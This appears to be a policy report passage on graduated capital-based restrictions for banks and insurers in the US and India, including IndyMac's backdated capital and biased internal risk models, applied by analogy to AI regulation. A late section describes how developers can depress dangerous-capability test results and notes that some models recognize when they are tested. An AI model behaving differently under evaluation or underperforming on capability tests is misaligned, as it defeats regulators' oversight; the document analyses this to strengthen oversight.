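A detailed formula gives accurate results only if the accounts it uses are accurate. An insurer must estimate what it will eventually pay on existing claims and set aside a reserve, which may prove too small. The American Academy of Actuaries' *PC Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) mentions two earlier studies in which regulators cited inadequate reserves in 58 and 62 percent of insolvencies.

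The formula gives insurers another reason to keep reserves low. If an insurer that expects to pay $100 million reports $90 million, its capital rises by $10 million. Its required capital also falls, because the charge for claims depends on the reserve it reports. Feldblum describes a third benefit: a low reserve hides the company's past underestimates, which would otherwise raise the charge. This last effect reverses once the true cost of the claims emerges. (Insurers can also use reinsurance to raise reported capital.)

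This probably helps explain why the charge for reserves had virtually no power to predict failure in the Cummins, Harrington and Klein study, even though it made up half of the industry's required capital. The trend test for life insurers has the same weakness, because it compares one year's reported capital with another's.

The charges also need constant revision as insurers buy new kinds of assets. In 2026 the NAIC was reconsidering its treatment of asset-backed securities and loans secured on assets that behave like shares. In 2025 it set up a separate task force to agree on principles for the whole system. *New NAIC task force urged to update RBC to avoid more insurer failures* (Hilton, 2025) reports one commenter's complaint that a concept from the 1990s did not reflect current conditions.

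### More time, and less pressure to act

Most insurance customers cannot start a run. Someone with home insurance can cancel the policy but can't withdraw money as a depositor can, and large liability claims may take years to settle. A commissioner therefore usually has time to wait 45 days for a plan, examine the company and order changes, time that bank regulators did not have during the final run on Silicon Valley Bank.

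Life insurers are a partial exception, because many customers hold savings products that they can cash in. *A 30-Year Retrospective of Risk-Based Capital* (Cramer, 2025) describes runs on several large life insurers in 1991, after heavy investment in risky bonds. One insurer that failed that year was well capitalized and had a top credit rating, but had invested heavily in commercial property. A capital ratio would probably have been no better a sign of that run than banks' capital ratios were of the runs in 2023.

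Cramer, a retired chief actuary of a life insurance business, thinks the ladder has worked well. By his count, 22 life insurers became insolvent in 1993 and 1994, and fewer than one a year on average since. He acknowledges that economic conditions were mostly mild and that regulators improved accounting and reserve rules, so it is hard to tell how much the ladder contributed. He also thinks many insolvencies come from poor management decisions, which a formula largely cannot measure. Since the 2008 financial crisis, larger insurers have had to give regulators a confidential assessment of their own current and future risks at least once a year.

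The absence of runs also has a drawback. An insolvent insurer can pay old claims from new premiums for years, much as the thrifts paid withdrawals from new deposits, and no run forces the commissioner to close it.

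## How India restricts weak banks on several measures

US banks and insurers face restrictions based mainly on their capital. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, can restrict a bank that breaches the limit on any one of several measures, so a bank with enough capital may still be restricted because of its bad loans. India has used such triggers since 2002, and GAO wants Congress to add them to section 38.

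Viral Acharya, then a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, explained why India looks beyond capital ratios in a speech, *Prompt Corrective Action* (2018). US banks have usually made provisions for most of the losses they expect, so those losses have already lowered their capital. Indian banks had historically set aside much less, which made their capital ratios look better than they should. To find losses that haven't yet been deducted from capital, the Reserve Bank looks at a bank's net bad loans, which are loans that borrowers have stopped repaying minus the provisions already made for them.

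### Three versions of the scheme

The Reserve Bank of India's *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA)* (2002) set different requirements depending on where a bank was weak. A bank short of capital had to limit the growth of its risky assets and submit a plan to restore its capital, while one with low profits had to contain its costs and stop renewing expensive deposits. If a capital ratio below 3 percent did not recover within a year, the authorities would take steps such as merging or liquidating the bank, though they could agree to extend this deadline. Rediff (2002) reported that two banks were already below 3 percent when the scheme began, one of them with negative capital.

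India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, rewrote the scheme in its *Revised Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Banks* (2017). The version in force since January 2022 is its *Prompt Corrective Action (PCA) Framework for Scheduled Commercial Banks* (2021).

| | 2002 | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trigger, total capital ratio | below 9% | below 10.25%, due to rise to 11.5% | below 11.5% |
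| First trigger, net bad loans | over 10% of loans | 6% of loans | 6% of loans |
| First trigger, profitability | return on assets below 0.25% | losses two years running | none |
| First trigger, leverage ratio | none | 4% or less | below the regulatory minimum |
| Limits on growth in risky assets | mandatory for a bank short of capital | discretionary | discretionary |
| A breach leads to restrictions | "will" | "would" | "may" |

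The current version has three thresholds for each measure. The capital requirement in the table is the minimum plus a buffer, which is 9 percent plus 2.5 percent for total capital.

| | Threshold 1 | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital ratio, points below requirement | up to 2.5 | over 2.5, up to 4 | over 4 |
| Common equity tier 1 ratio, points below requirement | up to 1.625 | over 1.625, up to 3.125 | over 3.125 |
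| Net bad loans, share of loans | 6% to below 9% | 9% to below 12% | 12% or more |
| Leverage ratio, points below minimum | up to 0.5 | over 0.5, up to 1 | over 1 |
| Mandatory actions | Restrict dividends; owners must bring in capital | Also restrict new branches | Also restrict capital spending |
| Discretionary actions | Common menu | Common menu | Common menu |

The Reserve Bank's many options include ordering a special audit, removing managers, restricting hiring, barring a bank from taking expensive deposits and stopping all growth in its lending.

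Over 20 years the triggers became stricter and the automatic consequences milder. An Indian bank now reaches the first threshold with more capital than a US bank has when it becomes undercapitalized, but it faces no automatic limit on growth. Acharya himself concluded that the 2017 version was less onerous than the American scheme. The Reserve Bank also lacked the legal power to replace a state-owned bank's management or force its sale, which only the government could do.

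### What a second measure catches

Suppose a bank has $12 million of capital and $100 million of loans, which count in full towards its risk-weighted assets. Borrowers stop repaying $10 million of the loans, and the bank will eventually lose $6 million of that. Under the current scheme, the restrictions the bank faces depend on what it records.

| What the bank records | Capital ratio | Net bad loans | Threshold reached |
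|---|---|---|---|
| The loans are bad, with a $6 million provision | 6.4% | 4.3% | 3, on capital |
| The loans are bad, with no provision | 12% | 10% | 2, on bad loans |
| The loans are good | 12% | 0% | None |

The second measure helps in the middle row, where a capital trigger alone would miss the bank. It doesn't help in the last row, because a bank that reports its bad loans as good makes no provisions for them. Its profits and leverage ratio then look healthy too, so all the measures fail together.

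Many Indian banks were in the last row before 2015. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Reserve Bank let banks set aside less money for restructured loans, whose terms they had eased. This gave them a reason to disguise defaults as restructured loans. The Reserve Bank withdrew the concession in stages from 2013, and in 2015 its Asset Quality Review checked how banks had classified their large loans. Acharya compared the state-owned banks that later came under restrictions with the other state-owned banks. The two groups' reported bad loans were similar until about 2014, but when he included restructured loans, he found that the banks later restricted had been deteriorating faster since 2011.

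The bad-loan measure lagged by several years, until someone other than the banks checked the loans. An AI regulator could repeat the mistake by adding more indicators that all depend on the same tests run by the developer.

### The state-owned banks after 2017

After the review, banks began to hit the bad-loan trigger. Lele reports in *IDBI Bank first under corrective action plan* that IDBI Bank was the first to face restrictions under the 2017 version, because of bad loans and repeated losses. BloombergQuint's *RBI Releases Three More Banks From PCA Framework* reports that eleven state-owned banks, half of all the banks the government owned, were eventually under the scheme at once. The eleven banks held 18.5 percent of the banking system's loans.

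In March 2018 these 11 banks as a group had a total capital ratio of 10.6 percent and a tier 1 ratio of 8.05 percent. Those ratios would just pass the US tests for a well-capitalized bank, yet about a fifth of the group's loans had gone bad. The comparison is rough, because the government had already given the banks new capital and the group figures don't show how weak the weakest banks were. Still, it is probably the best evidence that a bad-loan trigger identifies weak banks that a capital trigger would miss.

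However, the restrictions often came late. *Regulatory Credit Supply Shocks, Reallocation, and Real Economic Outcomes* (Bhamidipati, Kashyap and colleagues, 2026) lists the 11 banks and one small private bank that also came under the scheme. Eight of the 12 were already at the second or third threshold, so the scheme often skipped the first of its three steps, as the American one did for many banks after 2007.

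Lending at the 11 banks grew by more than 10 percent in 2014, but was shrinking by 2016 and still shrinking in 2018. Most came under restrictions only in 2017 or later, so the scheme can't have started the decline. Bad loans kept rising at first. Firstpost reported a Reserve Bank projection that they would rise from 21 percent of the group's loans in March 2018 to 22.3 percent a year later, before subtracting provisions.

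Meanwhile, in the financial year to March 2018, the government put 542 billion rupees (about $8 billion) of new capital into the 11 restricted banks and 358 billion into its other banks. The restricted banks received 60 percent of the new capital, though they had less than a fifth of the country's bank lending.

This money also helped banks leave the scheme. In January 2019 the Reserve Bank of India released Bank of India and Bank of Maharashtra, whose net bad loans had fallen below 6 percent. Oriental Bank of Commerce was still at 7.15 percent in its latest published results, but the Reserve Bank released it too after new government capital brought the ratio below 6 percent. New capital lets a bank make larger provisions, which lower net bad loans even if borrowers repay nothing. Two more state-owned banks and the private one left in February.

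The current version would have kept Oriental under restrictions for longer. To leave the scheme, a bank now needs four consecutive quarterly reports without a breach, at least one of them audited. The Reserve Bank must also be satisfied that the bank's profits will last, although profitability is no longer a trigger for entering the scheme.

### Whether the restrictions or the new capital helped

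Bhamidipati and colleagues studied secured loans to nearly 15,000 Indian companies between 2013 and 2019. They compared banks at the second and third thresholds with other banks, before and after the restrictions began. Banks came under the restrictions on different dates, and the researchers used those differences to separate the effect of the restrictions from general trends. They counted a company as risky if its profits covered less than twice its interest payments.

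Lending by a restricted bank fell by about 8.5 billion rupees a quarter relative to other banks, and risky companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of the fall. Risky companies that had borrowed repeatedly from these banks mostly could not replace the money, and their sales fell by 18 percent. Safer companies in the affected industries received relatively more credit and invested more. Some evidence suggests that productivity improved in these industries, but this evidence is weaker once the estimates allow for each industry's existing trend.

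The strictest test compares different banks lending to the same company in the same quarter, so a drop in the company's own demand for credit can't explain the result. In this test, the extra fall in lending to risky companies is clear only for companies that had already borrowed repeatedly from the bank. These are the most likely to be "zombies", companies that survive because their bank keeps lending to them. The restricted group also had only eight banks, so one or two unusual ones could affect the results a lot.

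The lending estimates include no measure of the government's new capital. New capital should help a bank lend more, so it is unlikely to explain why total lending fell. But it could explain part of the shift away from risky companies, because a bank with more capital can absorb the loss from admitting that a borrower is insolvent. Bhamidipati and colleagues cite earlier research in which lending to zombie companies rose after the 2015 review, apparently because banks had to recognize losses without receiving new capital.

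Borrowers in India sometimes stop repaying a bank that looks likely to fail, since it may not survive to lend to them again. Kashyap, Mahapatro and Tantri (2026), in *Preventing Defaults in Response to Deteriorating Bank Health*, compared banks on either side of the entry thresholds and found that the restrictions significantly reduced such defaults. They suggest that the restrictions signalled the bank would recover, and that an earlier reform of provisioning had made this signal more credible. But borrowers may also have expected the government to rescue a restricted bank, and a comparison at the threshold can't separate the two explanations if restricted banks had priority for capital. Ghosh (2023), in *Bank risk and returns*, found that banks under the scheme contributed less to risk across the financial system.

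Together, the studies provide reasonable evidence that the restrictions reduced risky lending. They don't show that the banks would have recovered without public money, and such a recovery seems doubtful.

### The dispute of 2018

By late 2018 the government wanted the banks it owned to lend more, and a general election was due the following spring. Critics said the scheme was depriving the economy of credit. The Quint reported that government officials on the Reserve Bank's board pushed to relax it at a meeting in October. In *Prompt corrective action or slow destruction?*, Bandyopadhyay called that meeting the longest in the bank's recent history.

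Acharya had told the critics earlier that month that total bank credit was growing at close to 10 percent a year or more, because healthier banks were more than making up for the restricted ones. He also argued that without the scheme, some banks would have lost more and needed more taxpayers' money. He was right about total credit, but its growth didn't help companies that had lost their only lender. Bhamidipati and colleagues later found that many risky companies were in this position. Acharya would have replied that the banks needed to stop lending to such companies.

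On 26 October, Viral Acharya gave a blunter speech about governments that interfere with central banks (*Great risk to nations from undermining independence of central bank*, 2018). The finance minister, Arun Jaitley, responded the next day that the way forward was more consultation (Roychoudhury, *Govt-RBI consultation way forward, says Jaitley after Viral Acharya speech*, 2018).

The board reached a compromise on 19 November. The Reserve Bank of India announced that its supervisory committee would examine the restricted banks, and that banks would have an extra year to build the last 0.625 percentage points of the capital buffer. Because the scheme measures capital against the minimum plus the buffer, the extra year stopped the first capital trigger from rising from 10.875 to 11.5 percent in March 2019, even though the text of the scheme did not change.

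The Reserve Bank's governor, Urjit Patel, resigned in December, and BloombergQuint describes the dispute over the scheme as one of many that led to his exit. Choudhury's *Three state banks come off RBI watchlist* reports that the supervisory committee, now chaired by his successor, Shaktikanta Das, approved the first releases from the scheme in January. The released banks met the numerical limits by then, so political pressure is not the only possible explanation. In April 2020 the government merged three of them into larger banks, which makes it hard to tell whether they would have stayed healthy alone.

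India's case was unusually difficult because the government owned the banks, paid for their new capital and had officials on the supervisor's board. Private ownership would have removed only some of the pressure on the supervisor, because opponents can blame the rule for a slowdown in the whole economy when it restricts half of a large group of banks at once. Restricting one bank mostly harms that bank and its customers. Opponents could make a similar complaint about a rule that stopped several AI developers in the same quarter.

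### Yes Bank and Lakshmi Vilas Bank

Yes Bank, one of India's larger private banks, collapsed in March 2020 without ever being placed under the scheme. The Reserve Bank had known for years that Yes Bank's accounts were unreliable. For the year to March 2017, Yes Bank reported about 20 billion rupees of bad loans, but inspectors found about 84 billion. In 2018 the Reserve Bank refused to let Yes Bank's chief executive, Rana Kapoor, serve another full term.

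Yes Bank met none of the triggers, however. Even the inspectors' figure for bad loans was about 6 percent of the bank's loans before provisions, so the net figure was probably below the 6 percent trigger. In September 2019 the bank reported net bad loans of 4.35 percent and a common equity tier 1 ratio of 8.7 percent, above the 7.375 percent below which restrictions applied. The profitability trigger required two consecutive years of losses, and the bank had made a profit in the year to March 2019.

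Yes Bank's deposits fell by more than a quarter between March and December 2019. On 5 March 2020 the Reserve Bank limited withdrawals to 50,000 rupees per depositor, and a group of banks led by the State Bank of India then rescued Yes Bank with new capital. Its results for the December quarter, published only after the limit on withdrawals, showed a common equity tier 1 ratio of 0.6 percent and bad loans of nearly 19 percent. Even then, net bad loans were 5.97 percent, just under the trigger, because the bank had finally made large provisions, which moved it from the last row of the worked example to the first.

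More measures of the same accounts would not have helped much, but two other kinds of trigger might have. One is a large gap between the bad loans a bank reports and those inspectors find, which the Reserve Bank knew about more than two years before the collapse. The other is a sustained fall in deposits. The 2017 version let the Reserve Bank restrict a bank at any time of year based on its own assessment, so it could have acted on either. Bhamidipati and colleagues note that some banks escaped restrictions after crossing the thresholds, even though a breach "would" bring restrictions under the text at the time. The 2022 change to "may" gives the supervisor more room to wait.

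The triggers worked at Lakshmi Vilas Bank, a smaller private bank in southern India, but late. The Reserve Bank restricted it in September 2019, based on its accounts for the previous March. By then it had too little capital, too many bad loans, high leverage and two years of losses. A test that requires two years of losses can't give much warning, and another six months passed between the date of the accounts and the restrictions.

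The restrictions could limit new risks but could not replace the capital the bank had already lost. The Reserve Bank rejected its proposed merger with a housing lender in October 2019, and the bank found no other rescuer in time. By March 2020 its total capital ratio was only about 1 percent. US regulators would normally have appointed a receiver or conservator for such a bank within 90 days, but the Indian scheme classed it only as a "likely candidate for resolution" and set no deadline. The Reserve Bank stopped most withdrawals in November 2020, 14 months after the restrictions began, and merged the bank into the Indian arm of DBS, a Singaporean bank. Depositors kept their money, and shareholders lost everything. The pandemic made new investors harder to find, but a deadline would have forced the authorities to look for a buyer sooner.

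## How firms manage the numbers that trigger restrictions

When a number determines whether a firm faces restrictions, the firm has a reason to manage it. Indian banks did this before 2015 by passing off defaults as restructured loans. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

A bank that raises capital to avoid triggering restrictions is doing what Congress wanted, but there are other ways to reach the required ratio. Suppose a bank has $9.8 million of capital and $100 million of risk-weighted assets, so its ratio is 9.8 percent, and it needs 10 percent to count as well capitalized. Each of the following steps would get it to 10 percent.

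| What the bank does | Kind of change | Capital ($ millions) | Risk-weighted assets ($ millions) | Is the bank safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells $200,000 of new shares | Real improvement | 10.0 | 100 | Yes |
| Sells $2 million of risky loans at their recorded value and keeps the cash | Real improvement | 9.8 | 98 | Yes |
| Puts off a $200,000 provision until next quarter | Timing | 10.0 | 100 | No |
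| Changes its risk model | Favourable modelling | 9.8 | 98 | No |
| Records next month's share sale as if it had already happened | False reporting | 10.0 | 100 | No |

A supervisor who sees only the ratio can't tell these apart.

### IndyMac's backdated capital

IndyMac was a large mortgage lender in California. In spring 2008 its auditor, Ernst & Young, proposed corrections that would have pushed its capital ratio for 31 March below 10 percent. IndyMac would then have needed the FDIC's permission to take deposits through brokers.

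The Treasury inspector general's *OTS Involvement With Backdated Capital Contributions by Thrifts* (2009) reports that on 9 May 2008 IndyMac's chief executive asked a regional director of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), whether the bank could count new money from its parent company as if it had arrived by 31 March. The director agreed. The parent put in $50 million that day, and IndyMac backdated $18 million of it, the amount it needed to stay well capitalized. IndyMac failed on 11 July, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of $10.7 billion.

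With only two months left before the bank closed, honest accounts would probably not have reduced that cost much. But the backdating kept the FDIC from learning that IndyMac had fallen below the capital threshold. According to ProPublica's *IndyMac Exposes Rift Between Regulators*, OTS told the FDIC that IndyMac held an $18 million note, a written promise of payment from its parent. The FDIC discovered only after the closure that the note did not exist.

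The inspector general also examined five other thrifts that had backdated capital. A senior OTS official ordered one of them to backdate. Another did so over OTS's objections, and OTS let the figures stand. That thrift's chief financial officer had told examiners that losing the well-capitalized label could cause a liquidity crisis. One of the five turned out not to have needed the backdating, because examiners later found errors that had understated its capital.

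Such falsification seems to have been rare. OTS found the five cases after identifying 82 amended reports that had raised a thrift's capital, though that search could miss a thrift that backdated money before its first filing. Supervisors took part, which is more worrying. If falling below a capital threshold could cut off a bank's funding, a sympathetic supervisor has much the same reason as the bank to avoid it.

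### Timing and accounting choices

Firms can do a lot to manage the numbers that trigger restrictions without breaking any rules. During the financial crisis, many US life insurers held mortgage securities that rating agencies had downgraded. Ellul and colleagues found in 2015 that these insurers tended to keep the downgraded securities and sell other bonds that had risen in value, which let them record the gains as capital. As interest rates rose in 2022, US banks reclassified about $1 trillion of securities to soften the effect on their reported capital, according to *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (2024).

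The evidence from Europe is clearer because banks there had an explicit target. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told large banks to raise their capital ratios. Mosk, Ongena and colleagues found in *Supranational Rules, National Discretion* that banks substantially increased their reported capital by reducing regulatory adjustments, the corrections that supervisors' rules require to the capital in a bank's accounts. Their equity did not rise to match, and their risk did not fall. The effect varied widely between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

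### Banks' own risk models

International rules agreed in 2004 let large banks estimate the risk of their loans with their own models, if approved by supervisors. The older rules required the same capital for a loan to a solid company as for one to a shaky company. Under the newer rules, a bank needs less capital for a loan if it thinks the borrower is less likely to default.

In 2007, German banks began using their own models to calculate capital requirements, switching one group of loans at a time. For several years, two banks could therefore lend to the same company while only one bank's estimate of default risk affected its capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that, for the same company in the same year, the estimated chance of default was 22 to 29 percent lower where the estimate determined the capital requirement. Using actual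 default rates instead would have raised the capital required for all loans under the banks' own models by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

The banks seem to have known that these estimates were too low, because they charged interest rates on these loans that were similar to those on other loans or higher. Yet there is little sign that anyone lowered existing estimates, since a borrower's estimate didn't change significantly when its loan moved to the new system. Instead, banks underestimated defaults more on loans they made just after the reform than on loans they made just before it. Estimates as a whole can apparently shift in a bank's favor without anyone falsifying a number.

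In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied large loans in the United States that several banks shared, so they could compare different banks' risk estimates for the same loan at the same time. Among 15 banks from 2010 to 2013, those with less capital reported lower chances of default. The difference reached one percentage point, enough to raise the capital ratio on a typical loan portfolio by up to a third, for example from 6 to 8 percent. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, which suggests that it did not arise only because more optimistic banks chose to hold less capital. The weaker banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates they charged.

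*Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) found less sign of a general bias. Nine large US banks often disagreed about the chance that the same loan would default, but only a few gave estimates that were systematically high or low. Much of the disagreement may be honest error, but that is only partly reassuring if the few banks with low estimates are also those with the least capital.

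Trading losses provide a quicker check than loan defaults. A bank's value at risk is its estimate of a daily loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. It should therefore breach the estimate about 0.63 times a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly observations of large banks from 2002 to 2013. Breaches averaged 0.54 a quarter, close to the expected rate, but the average was 0.09 before the crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. After allowing for conditions that affected every bank, they found that a one-standard-deviation fall in a bank's equity led to 1.17 more breaches in the next quarter.

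Regulators penalize a bank whose losses exceed its value-at-risk estimate too often. In simplified form, they require capital of three times the estimate and raise the multiple in steps as breaches accumulate, up to four for ten or more in a year. A bank whose true value at risk is $100 million should hold $300 million. If it reports $75 million, it holds only $225 million, and even the maximum penalty would only raise that to $300 million. The bank would also face closer scrutiny, but one that is short of capital today may accept that.

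The extra scrutiny starts at five breaches. Banks just over that line had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it, apparently because they had less left to lose. Poor models could explain some of this, though it is hard to see why models would get worse at exactly five breaches. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova suggest how banks might understate their risk within the rules. They found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods, and that reported risk varied with choices such as how much past data to use.

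### Moving liabilities to an affiliate

A firm can also keep a risk within its group but move it to an affiliate that the rule doesn't cover. From 2000, US states made life insurers hold much larger reserves against some policies. From 2002, South Carolina and then other states let insurers set up captives, companies that reinsure their own group's policies under looser rules. Vermont required a captive to have only $250,000 of equity.

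*Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2013) estimates that life insurers had moved $11 billion of liabilities to lightly regulated affiliates by 2002 and $364 billion by 2012. The risk stayed within the group, because the original insurer still owes its policyholders if the affiliate fails. After adjusting for this, the paper estimates that risk-based capital was 53 percentage points lower at the average insurer that used these affiliates, and that its chance of default over ten years was 3.5 times higher. These estimates depend on assumptions because most of the affiliates' accounts are secret.

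The arrangement also had benefits. Koijen and Yogo estimate that it cut life insurance prices by 10 percent at the average insurer that used it. *The Economics and Regulation of Captive Reinsurance in Life Insurance* (Harrington 2015), which the life insurers' trade association hosts, argues that captives were a cheaper way to meet the new reserve rules without excessive risk of insolvency. Whether captives corrected a mistake or removed a protection depends on whether the new reserves were larger than necessary.

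Regulators have been slow to respond. The reserves that US life insurers passed to affiliated and unaffiliated reinsurers rose from $710 billion in 2019 to $1.3 trillion in 2023, according to figures from the rating agency Fitch cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *Critics multiply as state regulators attempt to rein in offshore reinsurance*. In August 2025, the NAIC adopted a guideline that requires insurers to test whether the assets behind some of this business are adequate (Mondaq's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) describes the method). One critic complained that lobbying had reduced the guideline to a "disclosure only" exercise, and regulators drew no firm conclusions from the first filings. Regulators have since begun verifying offshore reinsurers' balance sheets, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators* (2026).

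### What the defences cost

Under the final Basel III rules, a bank that uses its own models must count at least 72.5 percent of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give. If the standard method gives $100 million and the bank's model gives $50 million, the bank must use $72.5 million. This floor limits how much a bank can gain from a model that understates risk, but it also requires extra capital from a bank whose loans really are as safe as its model estimates. A bank whose honest estimate is $90 million can still report $72.5 million.

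Requiring every bank to use the standard method would end the argument over models, but it would again treat loans with different risks the same. Santos (2018) and two co-authors studied rules that rely on credit ratings and found that banks with less capital chose loans more exposed to general downturns. The rules did not penalize this exposure if the ratings were the same.

Outside audits help only if the auditors check the evidence themselves. Ernst & Young found IndyMac's shortfall but accepted the backdating solely because OTS had approved it. The auditor was doing a quarterly review, which consists mostly of questions and comparisons. A full audit tests the underlying records, so it takes longer and costs more.

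Random inspection is cheaper because a large enough penalty can deter firms even if inspectors don't catch everyone. If understating risk saves a bank $10 million and inspectors check one bank in five, the penalty must exceed $50 million to deter it. A weak bank may be unable to pay that, or may fail before the inspectors arrive, so the penalty is least effective for the banks that most need deterring.

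Several measures are harder for a firm to manage than one, but they also bring more paperwork and false alarms. Measures that come from the same accounts can fail together, as happened in India. A better second measure may be one that the firm produces for business reasons and would lose money by distorting, like the interest rates in the German study.

### How developers can influence their own results

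An AI developer can make real improvements, choose when to test, choose a favourable method or misreport the result. The choice of method may matter most, because a test result depends heavily on how hard the tester tries. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, tested the released model in April 2025, and it solved about 10 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI tested.

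In that case OpenAI wanted a high score. A developer testing whether its model can carry out a cyberattack has a reason to prefer a low one, and could get it without lying, by giving the model less time or fewer tools. A regulator could compare the results with those of tests on which the developer wants a high score. A developer that advertises its model as excellent at programming but reports to the government that it is poor at hacking should have to explain the difference.

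The developer also chooses which version to test. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. A developer could make the same choices in a safety test, though neither example involved a safety threshold.

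Unlike a bank, a developer can also rewrite its own standard. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that those safeguards had to meet. They no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders trying to steal the model. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since skilled employees are very hard to guard against. Even so, it resembles the Bank Board's decision in the 1980s to lower a capital standard that thrifts were failing to meet. Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause.

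OpenAI may well have made an honest error when it underestimated the model that broke into Hugging Face. But the German loans show that estimates can be biased towards the convenient answer without anyone intending it, and a low estimate spared OpenAI the cost of monitoring. Developers' estimates aren't always biased this way, as OpenAI's early restrictions on Astra show.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, expects developers to game any score that determines their safeguards. The paper adapts Basel's capital rules to models that developers use internally, since most existing rules apply only when a model reaches customers. A developer can avoid some rules by keeping its most capable model in-house, much as an insurer does with a captive. One of the paper's scores multiplies a model's training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model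 can act and one for how many systems it can reach.

Small differences in judgement can change the score substantially in such a formula. A model trained with 10²⁶ operations scores 4 × 10²⁵ if the factors are 0.8 and 0.5. A developer that argues for 0.6 and 0.3 gets 1.8 × 10²⁵, less than half. Mehta proposes publishing standard tables for choosing the factors, making developers disclose both their own score and the standard one, and letting outsiders audit the choices, with penalties for serious misreporting. If Basel's 72.5 percent floor also applied and the standard score were 4 × 10²⁵, the developer's score could not fall below 2.9 × 10²⁵. Standard tables would still need judgement and could become outdated as models change.

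### What an outside team can check

Mehta points out that AI has no accounting identity to audit. A bank's assets must equal its debts plus its capital, and each entry should have a record behind it. Investigators could therefore establish that IndyMac's money arrived on 9 May and that no note had existed in March. No record shows what a model would have scored if its developer had tried harder. Testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. Loan defaults and trading losses also test banks' estimates fairly often, whereas a developer's low estimate might go uncorrected until someone uses the model in an attack.

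AI is easier to check than a loan in one respect, though, because a stored copy of a model doesn't change. An outside team can repeat the developer's test a week later, or run it with ten times the computing power, whereas nobody can make the same loan again under the same conditions to see whether the borrower defaults. Several teams could test the same model, much as several banks rated the same loans in Plosser and Santos's data. Plosser and Santos warn that banks may report what they expect other banks to report if they know that someone will compare their reports. Teams should therefore finish their work before they see each other's results. Some models can recognize when they are being tested, so even a rerun may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

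The reliability of a rerun depends on how much access the testers have. The developer would have to keep the exact version it tested, along with the software it used, and let outsiders do at least as much with the model as its own staff did. Outside testers often get less access than this. Mehta would count an hour of testing through an ordinary customer connection as a fifth of an hour with full access to the model's internals, although these figures are placeholders. Full access is hard to arrange safely, because each additional person with access increases the risk that the model will be stolen. A regulator could reduce the need for it by rerunning only a random sample of tests, plus any whose result fell just short of a threshold.

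Rerunning a test does not stop a developer from changing the threshold. A regulator could hold each model to the safety framework in force when its training began, and require approval for any later change that would weaken that framework.

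## Whether failure comes gradually or suddenly

Even an accurate measure is useful only if there is time to act on it. Graduated restrictions assume that a firm will spend long enough at each stage for its restrictions to work. A bank might need months to raise capital, and an AI developer might need weeks to build a safeguard. If firms went from healthy to disastrous in a day, most of the stages would be useless.

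### How slowly banks weaken

Most failing banks show signs of trouble well before they fail. *Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) covers most US commercial banks from 1863 to 2024, including decades without deposit insurance or a central bank. The data include roughly 5,000 failures and, according to American Banker's *Banks most at risk of failing share these three red flags*, more than 37,000 banks.

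Before they failed, these banks lost more and more on their assets, became less solvent, and came to rely on expensive noncore funding, which is money from outside a bank's ordinary deposit base, such as large deposits raised through brokers. *Why Do Banks Fail?* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) reports that the decline began many years before failure and that simple ratios from banks' published accounts predicted failures remarkably well. A supervisor can use these ratios to identify which banks to worry about, but not to predict the week in which one will fail.

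Runs were common before deposit insurance, but they mostly happened at banks that were already weak. Failures that involved a run were easier to predict than other failures. In a research brief also called *Why Do Banks Fail?*, Correia and colleagues conclude that in most failures depositors either did not run or withdrew from a bank that was probably already insolvent. Depositors also seem slow to react to bad news about a bank's finances, so a supervisor who reads the same accounts can act before they do.

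*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) finds that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with a high degree of accuracy. They usually close a bank based on the equity in its accounts, but that figure depends partly on the supervisors themselves, because they make troubled banks recognize losses. To isolate this effect, the paper uses differences in strictness during the 2008 financial crisis that did not stem from the banks' own condition. A revised summary of the paper reports that banks under stricter supervision recognized more losses, reported less equity and closed sooner. Their failures cost the FDIC less, though strict supervision could also reduce lending.

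How long a bank spends in each capital category depends partly on its supervisor. If the supervisor is strict, reported capital starts to fall earlier, while there is still time for milder restrictions. Under a lenient supervisor, the bank looks healthy for longer and may then fall through several categories at once.

Most of the banks in this long record were small, and for most of the period their customers had to withdraw money in person or by post. Banks' solvency probably still declines slowly today, but the record may understate how fast a large bank can now lose its deposits.

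### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

On the afternoon of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of the bank's deposits, and were due to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that morning, less than two days after the announcement. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve estimated that the two amounts together made up about 85 percent of the bank's deposits.

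No step in section 38 works at that speed, and even an order issued without notice couldn't have replaced $42 billion in a day.

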